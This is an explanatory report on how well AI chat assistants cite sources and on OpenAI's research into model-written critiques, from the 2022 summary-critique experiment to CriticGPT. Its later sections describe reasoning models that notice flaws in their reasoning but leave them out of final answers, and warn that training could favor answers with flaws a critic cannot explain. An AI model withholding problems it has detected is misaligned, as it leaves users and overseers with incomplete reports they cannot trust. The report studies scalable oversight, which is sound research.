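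In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested ChatGPT Search and seven other chatbots. It gave each one excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each article. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that ChatGPT Search misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signaled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

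This was a harsh test, because people rarely ask a chatbot where a paragraph comes from, some of the publishers blocked OpenAI's crawler, and the researchers ran each query once. But they chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Some of their complaints matter more to publishers than to readers. For example, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, but a reader could check a claim against the copy just as well.

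The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied answers to more ordinary questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages. The sample was 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. Overall, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

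Gemini accounted for many of the serious sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers. The figure for ChatGPT was 24%, according to Particle.news' *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds*. Particle.news is an aggregator, but The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* similarly reports that every assistant except Gemini was below 25%. In one answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death.

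GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, had a similar result on medical questions. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 questions, using an automated system to compare 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. With web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Unless most answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them, because if they were spread evenly, an answer with five statements would be free of them only 17% of the time. The automated scoring seems reasonably reliable, since in an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

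*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers but got 85.0% of the questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, and got 93.7% right. Across the six models, how often a model cited sources had no statistically significant relationship with its accuracy.

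Over 70% of the errors occurred because the model found no useful source or found the wrong one. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, models gave the 10–12% they found in English sources, but the BBC's Hindi article reported 7%. An answer like this could pass a citation check because the cited page contains the figure.

The most recent figures for ChatGPT are from *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026), in which two urologists in Turkey asked the same 61 questions of GPT-4o in December 2024 and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. The share of sources that fully supported their claims rose from 80.1% to 86.4%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Only 2.6% of the sources in 2026 gave no support. The urologists requested the references in a follow-up message,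 however, and a user who doesn't ask may get none. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found no citations in 55 of 380 ChatGPT responses (14.5%).

### Why the results differ so much

ChatGPT's failure rate ranges from 67% in the Tow Center's test to about 14% in the urologists' latest test. The model improved over that period, but the studies also counted different things as failures.

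| Study | Version tested | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | ChatGPT Search, February 2025 | Incorrect identification of a news article | 67% of answers |
| Wu and colleagues (medical) | GPT-4o with web search | Statement that its sources don't support | About 30% of statements |
| EBU | Free ChatGPT, 2025 | Serious sourcing problem | 24% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | GPT-5 with web search, February 2026 | Wrong answer about the day's news | 15% of answers |
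| Ekenci and Altan | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Source that doesn't fully support its claims | 13.6% of sources |

The scoring rule alone can change the result severalfold. In the cycling answer above, three of the 10 statements are not supported by their own citations. Suppose that pages cited elsewhere in the answer support two of those three. An auditor who checks each statement only against its own citations will report that 30% of statements are unsupported, while one who accepts any page cited in the answer will report 10%. An auditor who passes only answers with no unsupported statements will fail the whole answer.

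*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the largest audit of 2026, checked 98,020 claims from the summaries that Google places above its search results and found 11.0% unsupported. It used a lenient rule, accepting even vague support from any page the summary cited. For example, it passed a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., though the only page to mention that time was about the previous year's ceremony. Counting vague support as a failure would raise the rate to 15.4%. More than a third of the summaries also answered searches about sports, where many facts are simple and easy to find.

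WebGPT's own score also depended on a lenient rule. Chen and colleagues found that its passages fully supported 95% of its sentences, but they compared each sentence with all the passages it had collected. That figure and the 51.5% that Liu and colleagues found for commercial products therefore don't show that the products were about half as good. Liu and colleagues also required a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", whereas WebGPT's labelers didn't require one for common knowledge.

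The subject of the question also matters. A model can't have learned this morning's news in training, so it depends almost entirely on its search. The models that Suzgun and colleagues tested got 89–97% of the questions right with search on and 51–61% with it off. On an established medical topic, a model may know the answer from training and then attach a page that doesn't quite say it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

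### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI has published error rates for its models with browsing, but these measure whether claims are true, not whether the citations support them. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access look for errors in the answers. The rates below come from that document's chart "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)".

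| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3, a reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The chart also shows 6.8 correct claims per answer for GPT-4o and 7.2 for the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-4o therefore made about one incorrect claim per answer, and GPT-5 made about one every three answers.

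The comparisons between models are more reliable than the error rates. People who judged the same claims as OpenAI's grading model agreed with it only 75% of the time, and with that much disagreement, a measured error rate of 5% could be far off. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grading model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

Browsing itself seems to reduce errors, at least on obscure facts. When OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 by asking for biographies of notable people, the model's average hallucination rate was 1.0% with browsing enabled and 3.7% with it disabled.

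OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, which the urologists tested two days later, had error rates over 60% lower on the set of medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% lower on the other two. The test description mentions web access only for the grader, so the improvement may not come from better browsing.

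An OpenAI spokesperson replied to the Tow Center that the company had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of in-line citations and would keep improving search results. The statement did not address the center's findings and was nearly identical to OpenAI's comment on the center's earlier study of ChatGPT, from November 2024.

### Who opens the links?

Few people check citations, judging by an experiment from March 2024. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions on a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. This overstates how often participants read the sources, because a "check" meant holding the mouse over the citation number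 to see the web address.

Participants trusted answers with citations more, although the citations could not have improved the answers, because the researchers had ChatGPT write each answer before they searched the web for pages to cite. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Some participants saw random links from other people's questions in place of the proper ones, and answers with random links were trusted less than answers with proper links. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

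The experiment used short answers and did not use ChatGPT's own interface, and its participants were paid and had little at stake. People with more at stake may be more careful. In the interview study *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors described checking the references, and one used Perplexity because it gives sources.

Click data from Google are consistent with the experiment's result. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. The field experiment counted visits to the results below the summary, so it is only indirect evidence about how people use the links inside the summary.

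Checking a whole answer takes time. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each answer with citations. ChatGPT now tends to cite more sources than its rivals, with an average of 14.68 per answer in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of 2,848 responses from four products. At one minute per source, a user would need nearly 15 minutes to check an average answer.

### The risks that WebGPT's researchers named

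Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that citations could make people trust a model too much, and the experiment by Ding and colleagues supports that warning. The labelers in 2021 were paid to resist this effect, while users of the products are not.

OpenAI's researchers had also noticed that WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question. This weakness was still common in 2026. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in some of their news questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

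Unreliable sources, which led WebGPT to endorse the power of wishing, may now be less of a problem. Ekenci and Altan classified 77.4% of ChatGPT's sources as high quality in 2024 and 96.9% in 2026. But some cited pages may now be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports a study in which a detector labeled as AI-generated about 16% of the cited pages it could classify. Such detectors make mistakes, and a page written by AI may be accurate, but a user who follows one of these links may be checking one model's claim against another's.

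Citation recall and precision can't detect cherry-picking, so audits that rely on them leave that risk unmeasured.

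## Did model-written critiques help people find flaws?

In the critique experiment of June 2022, a model pointed out an answer's flaws to the labeler, whereas WebGPT's labelers saw only the evidence that the model had selected. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labelers who worked alone, and they caught more of the errors that other people had planted. The researchers did not train a model on the assisted judgments, so the experiment shows only that critiques helped the labelers.

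### One model for five jobs

The basic task was to answer a question about a short text by summarizing one aspect of it. Labelers wrote over 6,000 such questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, along with summaries that answered them. Saunders and colleagues then used behavior cloning to train a single model to write such summaries and do four related tasks.

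The table follows an example from their paper. The narrator of a story admires a quiet king who does all the work himself. The last words reveal that the king is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question asks about the story's setting.

| Job | What the model receives | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Story and question | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Detect flaws | The same, plus the answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
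| Critique | The same, plus the answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Rate the critique | The same, plus the answer and critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Revise | The same, plus the answer and critique | The kingdom is in Minecraft |

The researchers collected the training data in rounds because most of the jobs require an existing answer or critique. Labelers first wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them. Labelers then critiqued and revised that model's summaries, and later rated critiques written by the next model. The final data for this task included about 15,000 human-written critiques and 42,000 ratings. OpenAI told labelers to make each critique specific and to keep unrelated problems separate.

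The same model performed every task, so that any knowledge used to write a summary would also be available for critiquing it. A different model might have missed flaws only because it was weaker than the summarizer.

For the two yes-or-no jobs, the researchers turned the model's probabilities into a score:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, the score is 0.75. This is a flaw score (lower is better) when the model is detecting flaws, and a helpfulness score when it is rating critiques.

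### Eight critiques beside each summary

In the main experiment, labelers had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. They read only as much of the text as they needed and had no time limit. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, longer than those used in training, so that help could make more of a difference.

In half of their tasks, labelers had assistance in the form of eight model-written critiques, without duplicates and sorted by helpfulness score. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

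Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler wrote a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to spot. The researchers presented each summary with and without assistance, and gave each of these six conditions to a different labeler who had not seen the text before.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
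| Average rating of those summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took from the model. Most of the extra flaws they found with the model's help were minor, and most were omissions, but they also found more major flaws and more inaccuracies. Each critique took about a minute to write, and once the researchers accounted for the time spent writing more of them, the help made no appreciable difference to labelers' speed.

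In an earlier trial, labelers found more flaws when they saw more critiques, averaging 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. Adding quotations to the critiques did not help labelers find more flaws, but it saved them a little under a minute. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the text saved them about as much time.

Some of the rise from 54% to 78% may come from labelers accepting trivial or wrong complaints when they see eight of them. One randomly chosen sample in the paper is a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights. All five of the model's distinct critiques concerned the same mistake, "principals" for "principles", and two proposed a wrong correction. Labelers marked the other three as helpful. The misspelling is a real flaw, but finding it hardly helps anyone decide whether the summary is accurate.

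### Planted flaws

The misleading summaries gave the researchers a better test, because the labeler who had planted a flaw wrote it down and later checked whether other labelers had found it.

In an Alignment Forum post about OpenAI's announcement, Paul Christiano, who had worked with the team, gives a randomly chosen example. The misleading summary said that Israeli soldiers came for a girl's mother in the winter of 1990. The model's critique pointed out that the soldiers had taken her father. The labeler without help also caught the error.

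Overall, model-written critiques raised the share of planted flaws that labelers found from 27% to 45%. Each figure has a margin of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its standard error if the two groups are independent. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain, and labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The labelers who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether the critiques were valid. The valid share barely changed with assistance, which is evidence that labelers did not accept everything the model wrote. But because assisted labelers submitted more critiques, they also submitted more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply an increase from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 invalid critiques per summary, or about one extra invalid critique for every two extra valid ones.

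Christiano considered the test with planted flaws the cleanest in the paper. He called the work a "promising sign of life" and probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI in a realistic setting. However, he did not think it had yet shown convincingly that the approach would work for alignment in practice. He also found the control for time unsatisfying, since labelers could take as long as they liked.

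### Why the researchers stopped testing comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the most direct use of critiques would be to help a labeler choose the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues tried this first. They treated the pooled judgment of five unassisted people as correct and tested whether critiques brought one person's judgment closer to it.

Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. Labelers made comparisons faster with help, but the researchers found that they needed much more labeling to see any effect and dropped this version of the experiment.

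The main result is therefore about finding flaws, which is only part of judging an answer. Critiques lowered labelers' ratings of the model's summaries, but there was no independent check on whether the new ratings were more accurate. A labeler could find two real omissions in the better summary, overlook a false claim in the worse one, and make the wrong choice with more confidence.

### Can a model explain the flaws it detects?

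If an assistant can tell that an answer is bad but can't explain why, a labeler has little to check. The researchers wanted to compare a model's ability to generate answers (G), discriminate good answers from bad ones (D), and critique answers (C). The outputs are a summary, a yes or no, and a comment, which can't be scored directly on the same scale, so the researchers used each ability to choose an answer and measured the quality of the chosen answers.

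| Ability | How the answer is chosen |
|---|---|
| Generating | The model writes one answer, with no choice |
| Discriminating | The model writes two answers and keeps the one with the lower flaw score |
| Critiquing | The model writes two answers and a critique of each; a person judges the critiques, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins |

People can then compare each chosen answer with an ordinary answer from the same model. Ordinary answers win 50% of the time against each other. Even a perfect judge of two answers wins only 75%. Suppose the ordinary answer is one of the two. Half the time it is also the better one, so the judge keeps it, and the comparison is a tie worth half a win. The other half of the time, the judge keeps the other answer and wins outright:

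½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

With n answers to choose from, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2n).

The differences between the scores are the generator–discriminator–critique gaps. If D is higher than G, the model can recognize some of its own poor answers. If C is higher than G, its critiques help people choose better answers. If D is higher than C, the model detects problems that its critiques don't convey.

On summaries, both D and C were higher than G, as the researchers had hoped. But D was also higher than C, and this gap showed no trend with model size because larger models got better at both writing critiques and detecting flaws. People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, though apparently their choices were still not as good as those made using the flaw score.

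The researchers also used four synthetic tasks, in which a program could check every answer and critique. The model was better at detecting flaws than explaining them on 3-SAT, where it must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The reverse was true for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The gap between detection and explanation may have shrunk in larger models on most of the synthetic tasks, but it seemed to grow on RACE.

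C can be too high in these tests because the critic can guess that a digit is wrong and leave the decision to a checker, while the model's yes-or-no judgment counts without being checked. D can also be too high. On summaries, the model might mark an answer down because its style matches that of a labeler whose work often has flaws, without detecting any particular mistake. Some of the gap between D and C may therefore not come from errors that the model detects but doesn't explain.

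The gap still matters for oversight. If developers rewarded answers in which people, helped by the critic, could find no flaw, training would favor answers with flaws that the critic can't explain. In an appendix labeled highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues wrote that closing the gap would let people notice misleading answers and might be a substantial step toward solving the technical side of alignment.

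The flaw score was more accurate than the critiques, but developers who trained on it alone could miss flaws that people don't know about, because the model learns the score from human labels. If nobody knows about a common security hole in a kind of software, no label will mark it. A critic might still describe the hole, and a programmer who reads the description might be able to confirm it. This argument applies to tasks that are too hard for unaided people, and the experiment did not include any.

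The researchers also tested a simple two-step form of debate, in which an answer passes if the model can't write a successful critique of it. They gave the model pairs of honest and misleading summaries and used the helpfulness score of its best critique of each to pick the honest one. This worked less well than using the flaw score, even when the model wrote many critiques. They concluded that two-step debate would probably be a worse training signal for this task than ordinary human feedback. But the helpfulness score doesn't measure how serious a flaw is, so a spelling mistake could outweigh a false claim. A better score might change the result.

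### Revising an answer

Critiques can also help the model revise a summary. In another of Christiano's random examples, a summary about the 1997 Singer Akai Cup, a sports tournament, names the three national teams but not the winner. The model's critique points this out, and its revision adds that Sri Lanka won. Christiano noted that it was unclear whether this made the summary better or only longer.

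The researchers had the model write several critiques, pick the one with the highest helpfulness score, and use it to revise its answer. They kept the original answer unless the revision had a better flaw score. For the largest models, revised answers beat the originals about 60% of the time, while small models gained almost nothing.

That comparison doesn't account for the computation needed to write several critiques. With about the same amount of computation, critiques gave the model no clear advantage over trying again. Writing eight new answers and keeping the one with the lowest flaw score did about as well as using critiques, and revising the answer eight times without critiques and keeping the best version possibly did better.

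Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, found a clearer benefit with newer models. They compared revising from a critique with revising without one, on tasks such as planning meetings and summarizing news. Even a 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved revisions by about 10 percentage points on meeting plans and 5 on news summaries. A critic that small adds little computation when the other models are much larger, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain.

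Larger critics helped only slightly more than smaller ones. In one schedule, the small critic found a meeting that lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, while a critic with 32 billion parameters found that error and also another meeting outside the person's free hours. The size of the model that revised the answer mattered far more, and a model that was too small could make the answer worse.

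The quality of the critiques still matters. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a 2026 paper, critiques from weaker models improved the answers of stronger ones. But when the researchers deliberately used the worst critiques and allowed 16 attempts, the stronger model did slightly worse than with no critiques.

### An easy task with no answer key

People needed only about ten minutes to evaluate the summaries, so an assistant could add little. OpenAI acknowledged this and treated the experiment as a proof of concept. An assistant's help might matter more on a task that labelers can't do alone, but the critiques would also be harder to check.

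The method depends on critiques being easier to judge than answers, but the experiment provides little evidence that they were. Labelers ranking critiques by helpfulness agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked the summaries. The task also had no objective standard for a good summary, so labelers might be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good summary from a good critique of a poor one.

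Saunders and colleagues listed two further gaps in their work. First, they didn't use reinforcement learning, so the model imitated labelers and was unlikely to write critiques that no labeler would have written. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning for a critic of computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Second, Saunders and colleagues had yet to train the summarizer on judgments made with the critic's help, as recursive reward modeling requires. Such training might have produced better summaries, or summaries whose flaws the critic couldn't find.

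### Have critics kept pace?

In the 2022 experiments, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did, so their critiquing improved faster than their answers became harder to fault. Even the best model's critiques were clearly less helpful than people's, though they were better than those of an InstructGPT-style model with no critique training. The researchers warned that critiquing might lose this lead if developers used reinforcement learning to train models both to answer and to critique.

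*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence that critics can keep up with the models they check. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's, and critiqued the answers. When other models couldn't agree on a dispute, people settled it, judging only whether a specific alleged error was real. The models' critiques agreed with the reference model, GPT-5.4, 88–96% of the time, while the share of their own answers that were correct ranged from 16% to 99%. Models that often answered incorrectly could therefore still catch errors in other models' answers. However, because the reference is also a model, it might share the critics' blind spots.

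*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results on university-level proofs that experts had checked. GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model tested, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs at its highest effort setting. It both rejected the proof and soundly explained the flaw in 55.1% of cases, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. This gap between detecting and explaining flaws resembles the one found in 2022, though GPT-5.5 is a much more capable model.

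Kong and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping proofs on which repeated checks by a model gave conflicting verdicts. That probably explains some of the difference from the results of Marro and colleagues. But skill at writing proofs also did not always match skill at checking them. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs, yet such errors accounted for two thirds of the invalid proofs it accepted. Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs were much better at rejecting bad ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but hardly better at checking overall (0.21), partly because some of them also rejected many valid proofs.

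Several results suggest that training and prompting explain much of the lag:

- Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model to check proofs. When they rewarded sound explanations as well as correct verdicts, it rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs instead of 67.3%, though the test had only 94 proofs.
- *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic, trained only on programming, that judged answers from the stronger GPT-4o about as accurately as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.
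- Specialized prompts brought smaller models level with leading ones at checking competition proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026).
- *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that checking improves with finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria, although developers have put less effort into scaling it than into scaling generation.

These studies mostly concern code and mathematics, where an error is often easy to demonstrate. They provide less evidence about tasks like summarization. They also define a good critique in different ways. *RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by whether it leads to a better solution, because a critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

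*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output but caught the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. The 2022 critic received its summaries as finished text in a new prompt, which may have helped it avoid this problem.

A model's critiques do not always help in choosing better answers. For *Critique-Coder* (2025), researchers trained a coding model partly on critiques, and its solutions improved. They then had it write ten solutions to each problem and critique each one 64 times, but choosing the solution with the most favorable verdicts did not improve the results. In the 2022 experiment, a person had checked whether each critique was valid, which may be why critiques were more useful for choosing answers there.

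### Flaws that models notice but leave out

In 2022 the researchers had to use the model's flaw scores to infer which flaws it could detect. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check whether a flaw noted in those steps also appears in the answer.

Models often notice a problem in their reasoning but leave it out of their final response. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested five models on flawed requests that included images. On average, the models left out 46% of the problems they had noted in their reasoning. They detected errors about equally well in their reasoning but differed widely in how much they left out of their responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted 28% of the problems, and GLM-4.6V omitted 63%. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on requests for recommendations with false premises. They left out the problem in 27% of the cases where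 they had detected it in their reasoning.

These omissions differ from the problem in 2022, when the model had a direct instruction to write a critique. If a model has already described a flaw in its reasoning, training it to mention the flaw may be enough. But reading the reasoning won't catch everything. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, found that models sometimes recovered from errors researchers had inserted into their reasoning and reached the right answer without mentioning the errors.

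### Critiques of critiques

If people can't judge a critique, another model might critique it. Saunders and colleagues suggested this as a later step, in which assistants would help train other assistants. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each added layer of critique makes judging easier.

The first experiments used only people. Thirty-two participants took multiple-choice tests, including 64 mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination. Some answered directly. Others read two people's answers, critiqued them and then gave their own answer, and a third group did the same with two critiques. Accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% for those who critiqued answers and 91% for those who critiqued critiques. A third layer of critique raised it to 94%.

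More people had worked on each question at the higher levels, which could raise accuracy by itself. To control for this, Wen and colleagues took a majority vote among five direct answers, about as much work as one critique of critiques. The vote scored 82%, so extra effort could account for roughly two thirds of the rise from 66% to 91%. On a civil-service test, voting scored 84%, almost as high as the 86% for critiques of critiques.

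Layers of AI-written critiques helped people less. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone and 69% after reading two answers by a model with 72 billion parameters. They scored 70% when they also read the model's critiques of those answers, a difference of one question out of 64, and 66% when they also read its critiques of those critiques. Nearly all of the benefit came from seeing the model's answers. When models did all the work themselves, higher layers of critique mostly did not improve on their first answers.

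A second critic may be more useful for filtering out false complaints, such as the invalid critiques that labelers accepted in 2022. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to find flaws in mathematical proofs and added a check on whether the reported flaws were real, which greatly reduced the number of invented ones. It then used the improved flaw-finding model to train another that looks for and fixes flaws in its own proofs before answering.

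## Did critique models enter the training or use of deployed models?

The 2022 critique models helped people find flaws, but OpenAI did not use them to train other models. It first used model-written criticism in training with GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4 listed and corrected errors in its own answers, and OpenAI used the results as training data.

### GPT-4 corrects itself

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents the procedure as a remedy for closed-domain hallucinations, false details that a model adds when it should use only the text in front of it. It has four steps:

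1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations.
3. If it lists any, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. It checks the new answer for hallucinations. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a pair. If it finds more, the process repeats, up to five times.

OpenAI added these pairs to the comparisons that trained GPT-4's reward model. Suppose a user pastes in a hotel's description and asks for a summary, and GPT-4 adds a swimming pool that the description doesn't mention. GPT-4 then lists the pool as a hallucination and rewrites the summary without it, and the reward model learns to score the second version higher. If GPT-4 also made up a free breakfast but doesn't list it, both versions will include the breakfast, so the pair doesn't discourage that mistake. If GPT-4 wrongly lists a true detail as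 a hallucination, the pair trains the reward model to penalize that detail.

The reported gains don't show how much this procedure helped. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations in OpenAI's internal tests, but GPT-4 was a stronger model in general. OpenAI also said its work on hallucinations had raised accuracy from about 30% to about 60% on TruthfulQA, the test of common myths it had used for WebGPT. TruthfulQA supplies no source text, so that gain probably came more from a separate effort, in which OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and gathered new comparisons from labelers.

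The procedure resembles the critique experiment, in which a model also critiqued and revised its own summaries. Four of the seven people who wrote the 2022 paper (Jan Leike, Long Ouyang, Jonathan Ward and Jeff Wu) worked on GPT-4, but the GPT-4 report doesn't cite the paper. It cites OpenAI's August 2022 post on alignment research, which discusses the experiment, but for a different part of the training. It also cites a December 2022 Anthropic paper whose method had a model critique and revise its own answers, so the idea could have come from elsewhere. The link to the 2022 experiment is therefore classed as "Resemblance only", although OpenAI's account makes clear that model-written criticism helped train a deployed model.

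GPT-4's procedure also had a different purpose. In 2022, the critic pointed out a possible flaw and a person decided whether it was real. In the steps OpenAI describes for GPT-4, the model makes that decision, and the pair is added to the training data based only on the model's judgment.

### Planted bugs for CriticGPT

With CriticGPT, announced in June 2024, OpenAI again trained a model to write critiques for people. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that the company's Superalignment team trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* names the 2022 experiment as its closest predecessor. In both, the model received a question and an answer and wrote a critique. For CriticGPT, the researchers used larger models, took their examples from ChatGPT's real training data, and trained the critic with RLHF instead of behavior cloning alone.

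RLHF needs people who can tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the code. The researchers solved this by having contractors plant the bugs. A contractor inserted a subtle error into code written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though they didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description, and could easily see which critiques had found the bug because they already knew what it was.

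Saunders and colleagues had used planted flaws mainly to test whether critiques helped. For CriticGPT, code with planted flaws also made up most of the training data, and it seems to have been essential. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques of that code were better.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT identifies a real security hole, which is that the check also accepts files in folders with similar names, such as "/safedir_private". In a longer version of the example, CriticGPT also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, though the user hadn't asked for more.

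A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the system generate 28 candidate critiques for each answer and keep the one with the highest total:

total = r(critique) + λ × (number of comments)

Here r is the reward model's score and λ is a bonus for each comment. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with five comments scores 0.9. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique ranks higher. If λ is 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, so the long one does. The researchers could change λ without retraining the critic, but they didn't know which value would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to repeat the label collection and training for each value, which was too expensive.

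### What the 60% measures

OpenAI announced that people who reviewed ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. This figure is a preference rate from comparisons in which one contractor wrote a critique alone, another edited CriticGPT's comments, and a third rated both critiques without knowing their source. The rates below are for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had already caught once.

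| Critiques compared | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT with a person, against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone, against a person alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone, against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

If help made no difference, the first figure would be 50%. The published margin of error, 2.4 points either way, is only about one standard error. A conventional 95% interval would run from roughly 56% to 65%, so the benefit is very likely real. But the result doesn't mean that people with help found 60% more bugs or rated ChatGPT's answers more accurately.

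The unassisted critics came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers thought these contractors did worse than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

Having a person work with CriticGPT reduced the number of invented problems and trivial complaints, but did not make the critiques more popular or more comprehensive. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

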